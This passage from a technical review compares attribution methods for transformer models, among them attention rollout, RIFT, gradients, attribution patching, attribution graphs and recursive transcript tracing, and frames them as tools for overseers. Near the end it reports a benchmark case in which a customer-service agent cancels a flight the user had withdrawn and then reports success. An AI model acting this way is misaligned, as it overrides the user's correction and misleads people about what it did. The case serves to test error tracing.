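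Jin and colleagues found this pattern across three models from the Qwen3 family. Attention flow ranked the tokens exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 prompts. The bias was weaker but still strong in Llama 3.2, where the correlation between flow and closeness to the answer was between −0.67 and −0.55. For rollout, the correlation was between −0.91 and −0.54 across all the models. They also calculated rollout over only the first layers of two Qwen3 models. After two layers, rollout favoured late tokens, with a correlation of 0.59, but by the last layer the correlation had fallen to −0.66.

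Early tokens may also actually matter more on average. According to Jin and colleagues, the curves that *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* derives from its version of rollout match each position's average influence in trained models, measured with gradients. This match wouldn't make rollout a good attribution method, because a correct average over many texts doesn't identify which sentence mattered in a particular text. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) also argues that rollout shows only how a model routes information internally, not how much a token influenced the prediction.

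Correcting for position might help. Abnar and Zuidema suggested this for rollout and flow, and *Attention Flows for General Transformers* developed a corrected flow, but Jin and colleagues tested only the uncorrected versions. Combining paths might also help. In an example from *Tracing the Evidence*, the relevant part of an image ranked 51st by its best path but 2nd when the method combined all paths, including those through text the model had written.

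### The path of least resistance

RIFT, the method Jin and colleagues propose, scores a token by its best route alone. It treats the network as an electrical circuit in which a connection of strength c has resistance 1/c. The strengths come from the same ½(A + I) tables as in rollout. Resistances along a route add up, and the score is

RIFT(s) = 1 / (lowest total resistance of any route from s to the decision position).

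One weak link is enough to make a route expensive, since a connection of strength 0.01 adds 100.

The method doesn't have to check every route separately. It starts at the decision position after the last layer, where the remaining resistance is 0, and works down. At each layer, it calculates for every position j

remaining resistance from j = min over i ≥ j of [resistance from j to i + remaining resistance from i].

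After the first layer, this has found the best route from every input token at once.

In the comma example, the remaining resistances before layer 2 are 1/0.05 = 20 for the source, 1/0.45 = 2.22 for the comma and 1/0.5 = 2 for the decision position. Adding layer 1 gives these routes:

| Route | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source stays in place, then moves to t | 1 | 20 | 21 | 0.048 |
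| Source moves to comma, then to t | 2.22 | 2.22 | 4.44 | 0.225 |
| Comma stays in place, then moves to t | 1.82 | 2.22 | 4.04 | 0.2475 |
| t stays in place twice | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.333 |

RIFT counts only the better of the source's two routes, which gives the source a score of 0.225. It therefore ranks the comma above the source, whereas rollout with residual averaging ranked the source slightly higher.

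This follows from the formula and isn't specific to these numbers. In the layer where information moves from a source to a relay, the move adds at least 2 to the total for the source's route. A route that starts at the relay adds at most 2 by staying in place, and the two routes can be identical after that. The relay therefore scores at least as high as the source, unless staying in place in earlier layers added less for the source than for the relay. Like rollout, RIFT cannot show whether the relay had any content of its own.

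### How RIFT performed

Jin and colleagues compared RIFT with token replacement in four models: two versions of Qwen3-1.7B, one of Qwen3-4B, and Llama-3.2-3B. In most of the prompts, the model had to find a letter in a list of records mixed with or preceded by ordinary prose. Single-hop prompts asked for the letter in a record such as "river: M". In two-hop prompts, one record led to a word and another gave the letter for that word. In first-value prompts, each key appeared with two different letters, and the model had to return the first. Two models also answered questions about Wikipedia paragraphs by copying one word.

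For each prompt, the researchers chose 12 words, including those in the relevant records. They replaced each word with another of the same kind and measured how the output changed. For the lists, they measured the difference between the scores of the correct letter and a letter that appeared in no record. For Wikipedia, they measured the log-probability of the answer. They did this twice with different replacements and averaged the size of the changes to measure each word's total effect.

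They used one set of prompts to develop the method and fixed the criteria for success before testing it on 576 new prompts. The table shows the average Spearman correlation between each method's ranking of the 12 words and their ranking by the effect of replacing each one. The distance method ranks words by how close they are to the answer.

| Task | Prompts | RIFT | Distance | Rollout | Attention flow |
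|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | 283 | 0.55 | −0.11 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Two-hop | 34 | 0.68 | 0.50 | −0.03 | −0.50 |
| First value | 131 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.21 | −0.04 |
| Wikipedia | 128 | 0.68 | −0.15 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

RIFT's correlation ranged from 0.52 to 0.68 across nine datasets of prompts, each with one model and one type of text, and no baseline exceeded 0.37 on any of them. Distance did well on the two-hop prompts because the relevant records came right before the question.

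Replacement effects are noisy. Two different replacements of the same words produced rankings that correlated at only 0.59–0.71. RIFT's correlation with a single replacement was 0.48–0.63, or 77–96% of the correlation between two replacements. RIFT scored a whole prompt in about 1 to 3 milliseconds, while replacing every token took 4 to 11 seconds on the Wikipedia questions.

Much of this success comes from finding the right record. On the list tasks, a score that only marked the words of the relevant records would have reached a correlation of 0.65–0.70, higher than RIFT's. Among the other words, whose effects were small, RIFT's correlation was only 0.19–0.33. On the Wikipedia questions, though, RIFT did better than marking the answer and the nearby words that also appeared in the question, so it captured more than the answer's location.

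RIFT also beat gradient × input on the list tasks, and it beat a simpler attention score by a modest 0.03–0.20. The simpler score ranks words by the largest weight they received from the decision position in any layer, averaged over heads. Much of the relevant information in these tasks was therefore available without following any route through a relay.

The tests couldn't reveal RIFT's error in the comma example because the researchers scored only words. Replacing a comma that only relays information should have little effect on the output, but RIFT may give that comma a high score. Adding punctuation to the 12 tokens would show whether RIFT does this in practice.

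### Does the answer arrive in a single jump?

For the token that held the answer, RIFT's best route was a single jump in 94–100% of prompts. On such a route, information stays at that token for several layers, moves once to the decision position and remains there. In the list tasks, the jump usually occurred at layer 20 of 28 in the smaller Qwen3 models and at layer 25 of 36 in the larger one. If information travelled this way, relays would matter little, but the finding doesn't establish that it did.

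RIFT's formula favours routes with few jumps. If one of a layer's 16 attention heads gives all its weight to a relay and the others give it none, the average weight is 1/16, so the jump has a resistance of 2 ÷ (1/16) = 32. A route through a relay needs two such jumps, for a total of 64. A direct jump with an average weight of 0.04 has a resistance of 50, plus at most 2 for the extra layer in which the information stays in place. RIFT would choose the direct jump even though each jump in the relayed route has a higher average weight.

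The finding also concerns only the token that holds the answer, which in a two-hop prompt is the letter in the second record. The model may well copy that letter directly, but which letter it copies depends on the first record, and information from that record could pass through a relay. Gandikota and colleagues found this split in their image task, where the letter went directly to the answer while a relay carried its location. Jin and colleagues don't report separate routes for the first record, and only 34 of the 576 prompts had two hops, all of them for Qwen3 models.

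All the tasks ended with the model copying a letter or a word from a prompt of at most 307 tokens, and direct reading is likely to work best on such tasks. Jin and colleagues present the layer RIFT identifies as a hypothesis, and they didn't intervene to check whether the model reads the answer there. Attention knockout could test this by blocking the decision position from reading the answer token in the layers around the jump. If the model still gave the right answer, the information must have reached the decision position in other layers or through other tokens.

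## Do gradient attributions follow relayed information?

A gradient taken at the input covers every route to the output, including routes through relays, so gradient methods avoid the basic error of attention maps. But a gradient measures the effect of a very small change, and a model may respond quite differently when someone removes or replaces a whole token.

### Gradients in the comma example

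Let s and r be the starting values of the source and the comma. The output in the comma example is then 0.1 × s + 0.9 × (0.9 × s + 0.1 × r). The chain rule multiplies the slopes along each route and adds the products, as the earlier calculation did with attention weights. The gradient is therefore 0.91 for the source and 0.09 for the comma.

Gradient × input multiplies each token's gradient by the token's starting value. The source gets 0.91 × 1 = 0.91 and the comma gets 0.09 × 0 = 0, which equal their total effects. In a real model, each token starts as a vector, so the method multiplies each number in the vector by its own gradient and adds up the results.

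Gradient attributions follow relayed information only when computed at the input. After layer 1, the source's position holds 1 and the comma's holds 0.9, and the output's gradients with respect to these states are 0.1 and 0.9. Gradient × input at this layer therefore gives the source 0.10 and the comma 0.81. These values correctly show which states the last layer used, but the information had already moved into the comma by then. A tool that computes gradients at a late layer and displays them over the words of the prompt is therefore misleading in the same way as an attention map.

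In a real model, the gradient also passes through the calculation of the attention weights, so it can reflect a word's effect on which positions a later head attends to.

### Saturated attention

That part of the gradient becomes unreliable when a head is nearly certain where to look. Suppose a head reads two positions, one with value 1 and one with value 0, and gives the first a weight of 0.999. The softmax function, which turns comparison scores into attention weights, here depends only on the difference d between the two scores:

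weight on the first position = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ).

A weight of 0.999 requires d = 6.907. Suppose all of this difference comes from a word q elsewhere in the text. Without q, the difference would be 0, the weight would fall to 0.5, and the head's output would fall by 0.499. But the slope at d = 6.907 is only 0.999 × 0.001 = 0.000999, so the linear estimate of the drop is 6.907 × 0.000999 = 0.007, about a seventieth of the true change. The estimate is too small because the curve is nearly flat at this point, a condition called saturation. As a result, the gradient attribution includes almost none of q's effect on where the head attends.

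Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline b, such as a vector of zeros, to the actual input x:

IGⱼ = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (b + α(x − b)) dα.

The average slope along the line from d = 0 to d = 6.907 is 0.0722, and 6.907 × 0.0722 gives the correct 0.499. The method needs a separate gradient for each step along the line, and its scores depend on the choice of baseline.

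Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output's score backwards through the layers, dividing it at each step according to what each input contributed. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions. CP-LRP holds the attention weights fixed and sends all of the score through the value vectors. AttnLRP, from 2024, sends half through the value vectors and half through the attention weights to the queries and keys that produced them.

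Saturation also affects AttnLRP. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows that AttnLRP can be run as gradient × input with modified rules for some operations, but AttnLRP's rule for the softmax is ordinary gradient × input. In the example, AttnLRP assigns half of the head's output of 0.999 to the attention weights, and only about 0.003 of that passes through the softmax towards q. CP-LRP assigns nothing to q by this route.

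### Attribution patching

Activation patching needs a separate run for every component it tests. Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once, from two forward passes and one backward pass. If a component's state is a on the original text and a′ on a changed text, the estimated effect of patching is

(a′ − a) · (gradient of the output at a).

For the comma's state after layer 1, this gives (0 − 0.9) × 0.9 = −0.81, exactly the relayed effect. In a large model, the method avoids a great deal of computation. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

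Kramár and colleagues found two common reasons why attribution patching misses important components, the first of which is saturation. Their improved method, AtP\*, recalculates the softmax with the patched query or key and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. In the two-position example, it would use the true change in the weight, 0.499. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two more forward passes.

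The second reason is that effects along different routes can cancel. Suppose a component raises the output by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later components, for a total effect of 0.10. If the gradient gets the direct effect right but overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the two estimates are 1.00 and −0.99, and the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true total.

AtP\* deals with this by repeating the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect gives an estimate of 1.00, so the component no longer looks unimportant. Kramár and colleagues use the average, which does not estimate the total effect, to decide which components to test first with real patching.

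In the tests on Pythia-12B, the softmax repair produced most of the improvement for attention. The evidence for cancellation is weaker. Blocking layers corrected the scores of three neurons most. Two of them had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, which indicates cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been among its indirect routes.

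A small gradient score can also correctly reflect a small total effect. If a postcode raises a loan score by one route and lowers it equally by another, the correct gradient score is 0. An overseer who wants to know whether the model used the postcode would still need to examine the two routes separately.

### Errors from the rest of the network

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that most of attribution patching's error comes from how the rest of the network responds to a patch, rather than from the function the patched component feeds into. When they tried to correct neuron scores using only the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, the error exceeded 750%. The whole network's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the activation function's, and the two were almost unrelated.

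They therefore add the whole network's curvature to the estimate. If δ is the change in the component's state and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output, the corrected effect is

gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

Computing the new term takes one more backward pass. For large changes, the method divides δ into several steps and applies the formula at each one. In the two-position example, a single step raises the estimated drop from 0.007 to only 0.031, because the curvature is also tiny where the curve is flat. Five steps give 0.484, close to the true 0.499.

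Zhang and Wang compared these estimates with activation patching. The table shows the average error, as a percentage of the range of true effects, for the five components with the largest true effects. In the first three rows, the model completes a sentence with the right name.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
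| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

The correction nearly removes the error in two cases but barely helps with factual recall, and a single step makes the estimates for Pythia much worse.

One of the underestimated components is a GPT-2 head that helps relay the repeated-name signal described earlier. It ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction moved it up to 12th.

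Dividing the size of the curvature term by the size of the original estimate gives a warning score. It was 1.32 for this head and would be 3.4 in the two-position example. For Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. Only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off, so the score is better for choosing which estimates to recheck than for rejecting them.

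### When the source and the relay hold the same information

Relaying creates copies, which can make gradients vanish even when attention is not concentrated on one position. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0. Lowering the first position's comparison score moves attention to the second, which delivers the same value. The output doesn't change, so the gradient for either score is 0, even though removing both positions would change the output completely.

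The general formula shows why. Let aⱼ be the comparison score for position j, sⱼ its attention weight, and gⱼ the effect on the output of a small increase in that weight. The gradient for the score is

∂(output)/∂aⱼ = sⱼ Σₖ sₖ (gⱼ − gₖ).

If all positions with substantial weight deliver the same information, gⱼ − gₖ is 0 for every pair of them. The gradient then assigns no credit to whatever made the head attend to those positions. The gradient through the value vectors is unaffected, so gradient × input can still trace the content.

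Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair and found an average of 65 to 1,200 instances per input, depending on the model and dataset. These counts also depend on thresholds they chose. Their method, GIM, recalculates the softmax during the backward pass as if attention were more evenly spread, so that positions with different content also enter the sum. It also holds normalization fixed and halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. Without the halving, gradient × input counts the input's effect twice. For example, if a network multiplies 4x by 5x and x is 3, the product is 180, but gradient × input gives 360.

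GIM is meant to estimate the effect of changing several attention scores together. Zhang and Wang tested it by patching one component at a time, and it did worse than ordinary attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. As with the two passages about *Andor*, removing one copy and removing both are different experiments, and no single score can predict both results.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

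Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that integrated gradients can be no better than random guessing for some questions about a model. Their theorem covers attribution methods with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its output at the baseline, averaged if there are several baseline inputs.
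- **Linearity:** if the model simply adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a method based on Shapley values.

The theorem concerns how the output changes when one input varies within a chosen range around its current value. It assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside this range. It also assumes that the possible models include ones that show each of the behaviours being compared inside the range and follow simple piecewise linear functions elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this second assumption. Under these conditions, no test that uses only the attribution and must work for every possible model can distinguish two behaviours better than chance.

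A loan model with a single input, income, shows how this happens. Let the current income be 1 and the baseline 0. Integrated gradients then equals f(1) − f(0), whatever happens in between. Consider three models with f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1:

| Model | Score for income | Effect of slightly higher income |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily | 1 | Output rises |
| Reaches 1 at an income of 0.5, then stays flat | 1 | No change |
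| Reaches 2 at an income of 0.5, then falls | 1 | Output falls |

The score of 1 is correct for all three as a comparison with an income of 0, but it doesn't indicate whether the applicant should earn a little more or less.

The theorem does not rule out using the plain gradient for small enough changes. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient reliably shows whether a model is sensitive to such changes, and the gradients in the example do distinguish the three models. But replacing a token is a large change, and for large changes the plain gradient can fail badly, as it did in the two-position example. The theorem also does not rule out running the model repeatedly with different inputs, which Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

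The theorem requires a test to work for every possible model, so attributions could still be useful for the networks people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on tabular data and images. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing at predicting the direction of a change and at finding inputs the model was sensitive to. Plain gradients could do better on simple tables but not on images. Bilodeau and colleagues didn't test language models, where typical performance may differ.

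### Attribution graphs and frozen attention

Attribution graphs trace contributions between features inside the model, where a feature is a learned unit that responds to a particular kind of content. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, build them as follows:

1. They replace each feed-forward layer with a transcoder, a network that imitates the layer using many units, only a few of which are active at a time.
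2. They hold all attention weights and normalization factors at their values from the original run. What remains is linear in the units' activity, so contributions simply add up.
3. They calculate how much each unit contributed to later units and to the score of the output token.
4. They add up the contributions between units at each pair of tokens, which gives a graph between tokens.

Such a graph would trace the comma example correctly, because the attention weights in that example are fixed. In the two-position example, it would assign 0.999 to the first position and 0 to q, even though removing q would halve the output. Freezing the attention weights removes the saturated softmax from the calculation, but it also removes the only route by which q affects the output.

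The omission would matter in Gandikota and colleagues' image task. A graph with frozen attention could show how the letter gets from its panel to the answer, but not how the word "star" affects which panel the model chooses.

Franco and Crovella supply part of this missing step. A head's comparison score depends on the reading state x, the state y that it may read, and a matrix W that belongs to the head. A standard decomposition splits W into pairs of directions u and v, each with a strength σ, so that

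score = xᵀWy = Σₖ σₖ (x · uₖ)(vₖ · y).

Each term is the part of the score that comes from one kind of match between the two states. Franco and Crovella use these directions to isolate the signals that cause a head to attend to a token. They can then find the components involved for a particular prompt in a single forward pass. Unpack splits credit equally for the same purpose, while Franco and Crovella prove that the signals they isolate causally affect attention.

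### Using graphs to detect failures

An attribution graph might help an overseer even if it doesn't fully explain an answer. Guo and colleagues examined whether the graphs of correct and incorrect answers differ in shape when a model answers from retrieved documents. Llama-3 8B answered questions that required facts from several passages, and a second model judged the answers. The researchers compared the graphs of 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers for each of three datasets.

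The graphs of correct answers were deeper and less fragmented than those of incorrect answers, with longer chains of contributions and more connections between tokens. They also depended less on a single central token and had more activity in the middle layers, roughly 8 to 18. Qwen-3 8B showed similar differences. The pattern fits Biran and colleagues' results on two-step questions, though easier questions might produce both correct answers and better-connected graphs.

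Guo and colleagues used these features to build a detector for wrong answers. A detector needs only a reliable difference between the graphs of right and wrong answers, so it could work even if the graphs misidentified the sources. Good detection therefore would not show that a particular graph had traced an answer to the right document.

They also suggest that the failures occur because, when passages contain both relevant and distracting material, the model matches surface wording and relies too much on the retrieved text and too little on the question. They report that strengthening the question's influence reduced errors, which is better evidence for this explanation than the graphs alone. A question can guide an answer by directing attention to the right passage, but attribution with frozen attention omits that part of its influence.

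### Recent comparisons with removal tests

Comparisons of gradient methods with actual removals give results that depend on both the method and the test. In Jin and colleagues' retrieval tasks, gradient × input scores had a correlation of only 0.18–0.33 with the effects of replacing tokens. A study by You and colleagues tested other methods on BERT, using short sentences and long film reviews. They measured how well each method's scores correlated with the effect of masking one token at a time. They also removed tokens cumulatively, once starting with the highest-scored and once with the lowest-scored, and measured the gap between the resulting outputs. A larger gap means the method better separates important tokens from unimportant ones.

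| Method | Correlation, short | Correlation, long | Gap, short | Gap, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| Masking one token at a time | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

CP-LRP's lead on short texts suggests that sending credit back through the softmax makes attributions worse there, on balance. But a low correlation with single-token effects may reflect a weakness of that test as well as of the attribution. On long reviews (last row), both LRP methods ordered tokens for cumulative removal much better than the single-token effects did. Long reviews often repeat an opinion, so removing one word may change little.

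AttnLRP also did well in Edin and colleagues' tests on newer models, which removed the highest-scoring tokens and measured the damage to the model's answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average scores over six datasets were 0.41 for gradient × input, 0.47 for integrated gradients, 0.65 for AttnLRP and 0.67 for GIM. Integrated gradients was especially inconsistent, scoring between 0.46 and 0.67 on the six datasets for one Qwen2.5 model but almost 0 on five of them for a smaller Qwen2.5 model.

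Self-repair explains little of the plain gradient's weakness in these tests. For Llama-3.2 1B on yes-or-no questions, GIM scored 0.69 in full and 0.68 without its change to the softmax. Removing fixed normalization instead lowered the score to 0.36, and removing the step that halves gradients lowered it to 0.45.

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, combine three measurements. For token i, the score is

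Mᵢ × (0.5 Sᵢ + 0.5 Kᵢ).

Mᵢ comes from attention rollout weighted by the lengths of value vectors. Sᵢ measures how strongly the output's slope changes near the token's vector, and Kᵢ measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change when the token is masked. In the comma example, HETA would give the comma a score of 0, because the output's slope is constant near its vector and masking the comma changes nothing.

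HETA scored much higher than the other methods in a test that perturbs tokens according to their attribution scores. On a task with related words far apart, it scored 10.3 with GPT-J, compared with 2.05 for the next best method, 1.87 for integrated gradients and 0.41 for rollout. Its lead was similar with Llama-3.1-70B. Part of this advantage is unsurprising because HETA, unlike the other methods listed, already includes the results of masking every token.

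A second test checked whether the scores fell on the passage that contained the answer rather than on an unrelated story. GPT-4o and GPT-5 marked the relevant words, so this test measures whether an attribution looks right more than whether it is faithful. The published results are also hard to interpret. HETA's scores are never negative and the test scales them to add up to 1, so the result as defined cannot exceed 1, but the paper reports values from 4.25 to 5.10.

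The curvature term may contribute less than the method's name suggests. Pramanik and colleagues introduced it to find influence that saturated gradients miss, but in the two-position example the curvature is 0.000997, about as small as the slope. The masking term would have to detect q there, and multiplying by Mᵢ could still suppress q's effect, because rollout counts only the content that attention moves, not what determines where attention goes. An overseer who has already run the model with each token masked can look at the masking effects directly, before a rollout score scales them down.

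## What happens when the relay is text the model wrote itself?

Many models now write plans, summaries and reasoning before they answer, and later words can depend on this text instead of on the original input. An attribution method applied to the finished text treats the model's own words as fixed inputs, so it misses how the original input affected which words the model wrote. Even a gradient taken at the original input misses this, because it covers only the routes within a single pass.

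### Summaries, tool calls and reasoning steps

An assistant that has read a long contract may summarize it and later answer questions from the summary. The summary then relays the contract's content, along with any omissions or mistakes the assistant made in summarizing it. If the software removes the contract from the context to save space, a tool that reads only the current text cannot find the contract.

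A tool call is a request that the model writes for other software, such as a database lookup. The model may copy a customer's ID from an early message into the call, and the database then returns the customer's booking. The booking depends on the ID only through the database, so no attention weight or gradient inside the model reflects the link between them. An attribution method has to add that link separately.

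Reasoning steps relay intermediate results. Once a model has written that 17 boxes of 24 items hold 408 items, it can use 408 without returning to 17 and 24. *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks* (2026) reports a related tendency in several reasoning models. In their deep layers, the closing summary attends increasingly to itself and the last few steps, while its link to the rest of the reasoning weakens.

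### A refund claim traced to the wrong message

Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026), in *Tokengeist*, give an example from airline customer service. They number the turns of the conversation, where a turn is one message from the customer, the assistant or a tool:

- **Turn 3:** the customer gives a user ID.
- **Turn 9:** a series of lookups that began with this ID returns the booking, including a field for travel insurance.
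- **Turn 23:** the customer gives a health reason for cancelling.
- **Turn 24:** the assistant combines the health reason with the insurance field and judges whether the customer is eligible for a refund.
- **Turn 27:** a tool confirms the cancellation.
- **Turn 28:** the assistant writes that "your travel insurance will provide a full refund".

The refund claim is based on the judgment in turn 24, which is based on turns 9 and 23. Flat attribution scored turn 27 highest, although that turn contains nothing about insurance, and missed turns 3 and 23. An overseer who checked turn 27 could not tell whether the claim is true. If it is false, the assistant may have misread the insurance field or misjudged the illness, and turn 27 would not show either mistake.

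Tang and colleagues call this failure provenance collapse, where flat attribution stops at an intermediate turn and misses the source behind it. They explain that the model has little need to attend to a source when an intermediate turn already contains the information it needs. A low score for turn 23 can therefore accurately describe how the model wrote turn 28, given all the text before it. But the overseer wants to know how the conversation led to a refund, and the score doesn't show that.

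### Tracing one turn at a time

Tokengeist, the method Tang and colleagues propose, repeats an ordinary attribution until it reaches text that came from outside the model:

1. Score every earlier sentence for its influence on the phrase to be explained. Give each turn the score of its highest-scoring sentence.
2. Select the three highest-scoring turns.
3. Treat a user or system message as a source and stop there. From a tool result, go to the assistant turn that made the call. For an assistant turn, attribute its whole content to the text before it in the same way.
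4. Continue for at most eight steps. Then, for each turn, keep only the links that score at least 0.85 times as much as its strongest link.

For example, if a turn's strongest link scores 0.10, the trace keeps a link that scores 0.09 and drops one that scores 0.08. The scores in step 1 can come from averaged attention, ContextCite, AT2, AttnTrace or any other method. Flat attribution is the same procedure stopped after one step. With averaged attention, the full trace took about 0.6 seconds on the shorter conversations, and flat attribution took 0.2 seconds.

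Recursion traces back in several shorter steps instead of one long one. It loses precision because it attributes each assistant turn as a whole. If turn 24 had also answered a question about baggage, the trace could follow that question back to its source, even though the question had nothing to do with the refund claim.

### How much recursion adds

Tang and colleagues built MTCABench, a benchmark of 3,970 target phrases from 685 conversations. Each phrase has a reference graph of the turns it depends on. The longest chain from a phrase to a source averages 3.6 links in the 109 conversations from ConFETTI. In the 576 from TauBench, it averages 6.9 links, with a maximum of 17.

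Source recall is the share of original sources in the reference graph that a method reached. With averaged attention, it was 11–38% for flat attribution and 82–94% for recursive attribution across four models and both collections. Some other flat scorers did better than flat averaged attention, with AttnTrace reaching 55% in the best case.

A method can raise its recall by visiting many turns, so Tang and colleagues also calculated edge F1, which penalizes both wrong and missing links. The table shows percentages averaged over the four models. Text similarity compares the wording of two passages without using the attributing model's internals.

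| Method | Source recall, ConFETTI | Source recall, TauBench | Edge F1, ConFETTI | Edge F1, TauBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, flat | 33.7 | 15.4 | 38.4 | 18.8 |
| Attention, flat, with tool links | 52.0 | 16.2 | 56.7 | 30.4 |
| Attention, recursive | 91.9 | 86.9 | 70.3 | 52.5 |
| Text similarity, flat | 58.5 | 39.8 | 26.7 | 10.3 |
| Text similarity, recursive | 80.7 | 76.5 | 37.4 | 14.7 |

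The second row adds only the fixed link from each tool result to its call. This accounts for more than half of the gain in edge F1 on ConFETTI and about a third on TauBench. Some of that gain arises because the instructions for writing the reference graphs contain the same rule. On TauBench, the tool links add less than one point of source recall and recursion then adds about 71 more, so finding the original sources in long conversations depends on recursion.

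The text similarity results support this, since recursion helps even a scorer that ignores the model. They also weaken source recall as evidence about the model's computation, because following similar wording from turn to turn finds more than three quarters of the sources. The attention scores help more with identifying the graph's links. Recursion also raised ContextCite's edge F1 from 38 to 66 on ConFETTI and from 17 to 49 on TauBench.

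Sources several links away also tend to be far back in the text, where attribution may be weaker for other reasons. To separate these effects, Tang and colleagues grouped sources by both number of links and distance in the text. Among ConFETTI sources within four turns of the target, flat attention found 65% of those one link away and 30% of those two or three links away, so the number of links matters even at short distances. Distance matters too. Flat attention found only 32% of sources that were one link away but at least ten turns back, and on TauBench, distance alone lowered the share found from 59% to 19%. Recursion helped both with sources more links away and with sources farther back, so its gain isn't purely a measure of provenance collapse.

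Tracing can also locate the origin of an error. In one conversation, a user asks to cancel a flight and a hotel, then says to cancel only the hotel. The agent cancels the flight anyway and reports success. The useful trace leads to the first request, which the agent followed, rather than the correction it ignored. On wrong or unsupported statements like this one, recursive attention scored an F1 of 0.66 at finding the text behind the error, compared with 0.16 for flat attention. Such statements account for only 108 of the benchmark's 3,970 phrases.

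### Models tracing their own transcripts

In the main tests, the model used for attribution read conversations it had not written. In TauBench, for example, GPT-4.1 wrote the assistant turns and a much smaller open model read them. The smaller model's attention shows how that model processes the transcript, which may differ from how GPT-4.1 produced its turns.

Tang and colleagues therefore had Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B rewrite the assistant turns, then traced the result. They copied the user messages and tool results from the original record. A copied tool result makes sense only after the original tool call, so they gave the model up to eight attempts at each call and accepted one that matched the record. The models reproduced 44–51% of the calls. The researchers counted a phrase only if the model had written every assistant turn on the path from that phrase to the sources.

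| Model and collection | Phrases | Source recall, flat | Source recall, recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ConFETTI | 291 | 70.1 | 97.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ConFETTI | 242 | 63.9 | 93.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TauBench | 398 | 31.3 | 89.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TauBench | 319 | 27.0 | 90.8 |

These results, again with averaged attention, confirm that recursion also helps when a model traces its own text. Flat attribution did better here than in the main tests, at least partly because the selection favoured short chains. The more turns there were on a phrase's path, the more likely it was that the model had failed to reproduce one of them.

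The researchers also checked whether attention computed afterwards matches the model's attention as it wrote the text. For 36 turns by Llama, the two agreed almost exactly and gave identical rankings of the earlier turns. When they left out the system prompt, the three highest-ranked turns matched in at most 8% of cases. To reconstruct an agent's attention, an overseer therefore needs the exact text the agent had, including hidden instructions.

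### What the reference graphs measure

Recovering the original attention still doesn't establish what caused the output. The benchmark can't establish this either, because its reference graphs come from four GPT models that read the conversations and judged which earlier turns each phrase depended on. Three authors reviewed 100 graphs from the first model and accepted 95, some with minor problems. The three later models agreed closely on which turns to include, with F1 scores of 0.91–0.93. A majority vote then selected most of the final graphs, and a human reviewer decided the few cases without sufficient agreement.

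This procedure can establish that an earlier turn contains the information a later one needs, but not that the agent used it. Suppose the airline assistant had ignored the insurance field and promised a refund because such conversations usually end with one. The text would be the same, so the reference graph probably would be too, and a method would get full credit for tracing the refund to a field that had no influence. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their scores measure agreement with the annotations, not with the model's internal causes.

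The same limitation affects the paper's argument for using one model to trace another's transcript. The paper notes that recursive attribution beats flat attribution in both settings, but both comparisons use annotations as the standard. They therefore show that the smaller model can find relevant text, not that it has found what influenced GPT-4.1.

The models used for attribution had at most 8 billion parameters, and all the conversations were in English. Long chains in the benchmark almost always involve tool calls, so the results may not hold for ordinary conversations or multi-agent systems.

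### Credit that stops at the reasoning

Tokengeist works with whole turns, but a single turn can contain thousands of tokens of reasoning. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined how this reasoning affects AttnLRP, one of the gradient-like methods described earlier. Qwen-3 8B had to follow a chain of variable assignments scattered through a text. As its reasoning grew longer, the share of attribution on the reasoning rose from about 80% to over 90%, and the share of relevant input tokens among the top tenth fell from 26% to below 10%. This pilot used a single example, so the percentages only illustrate the problem.

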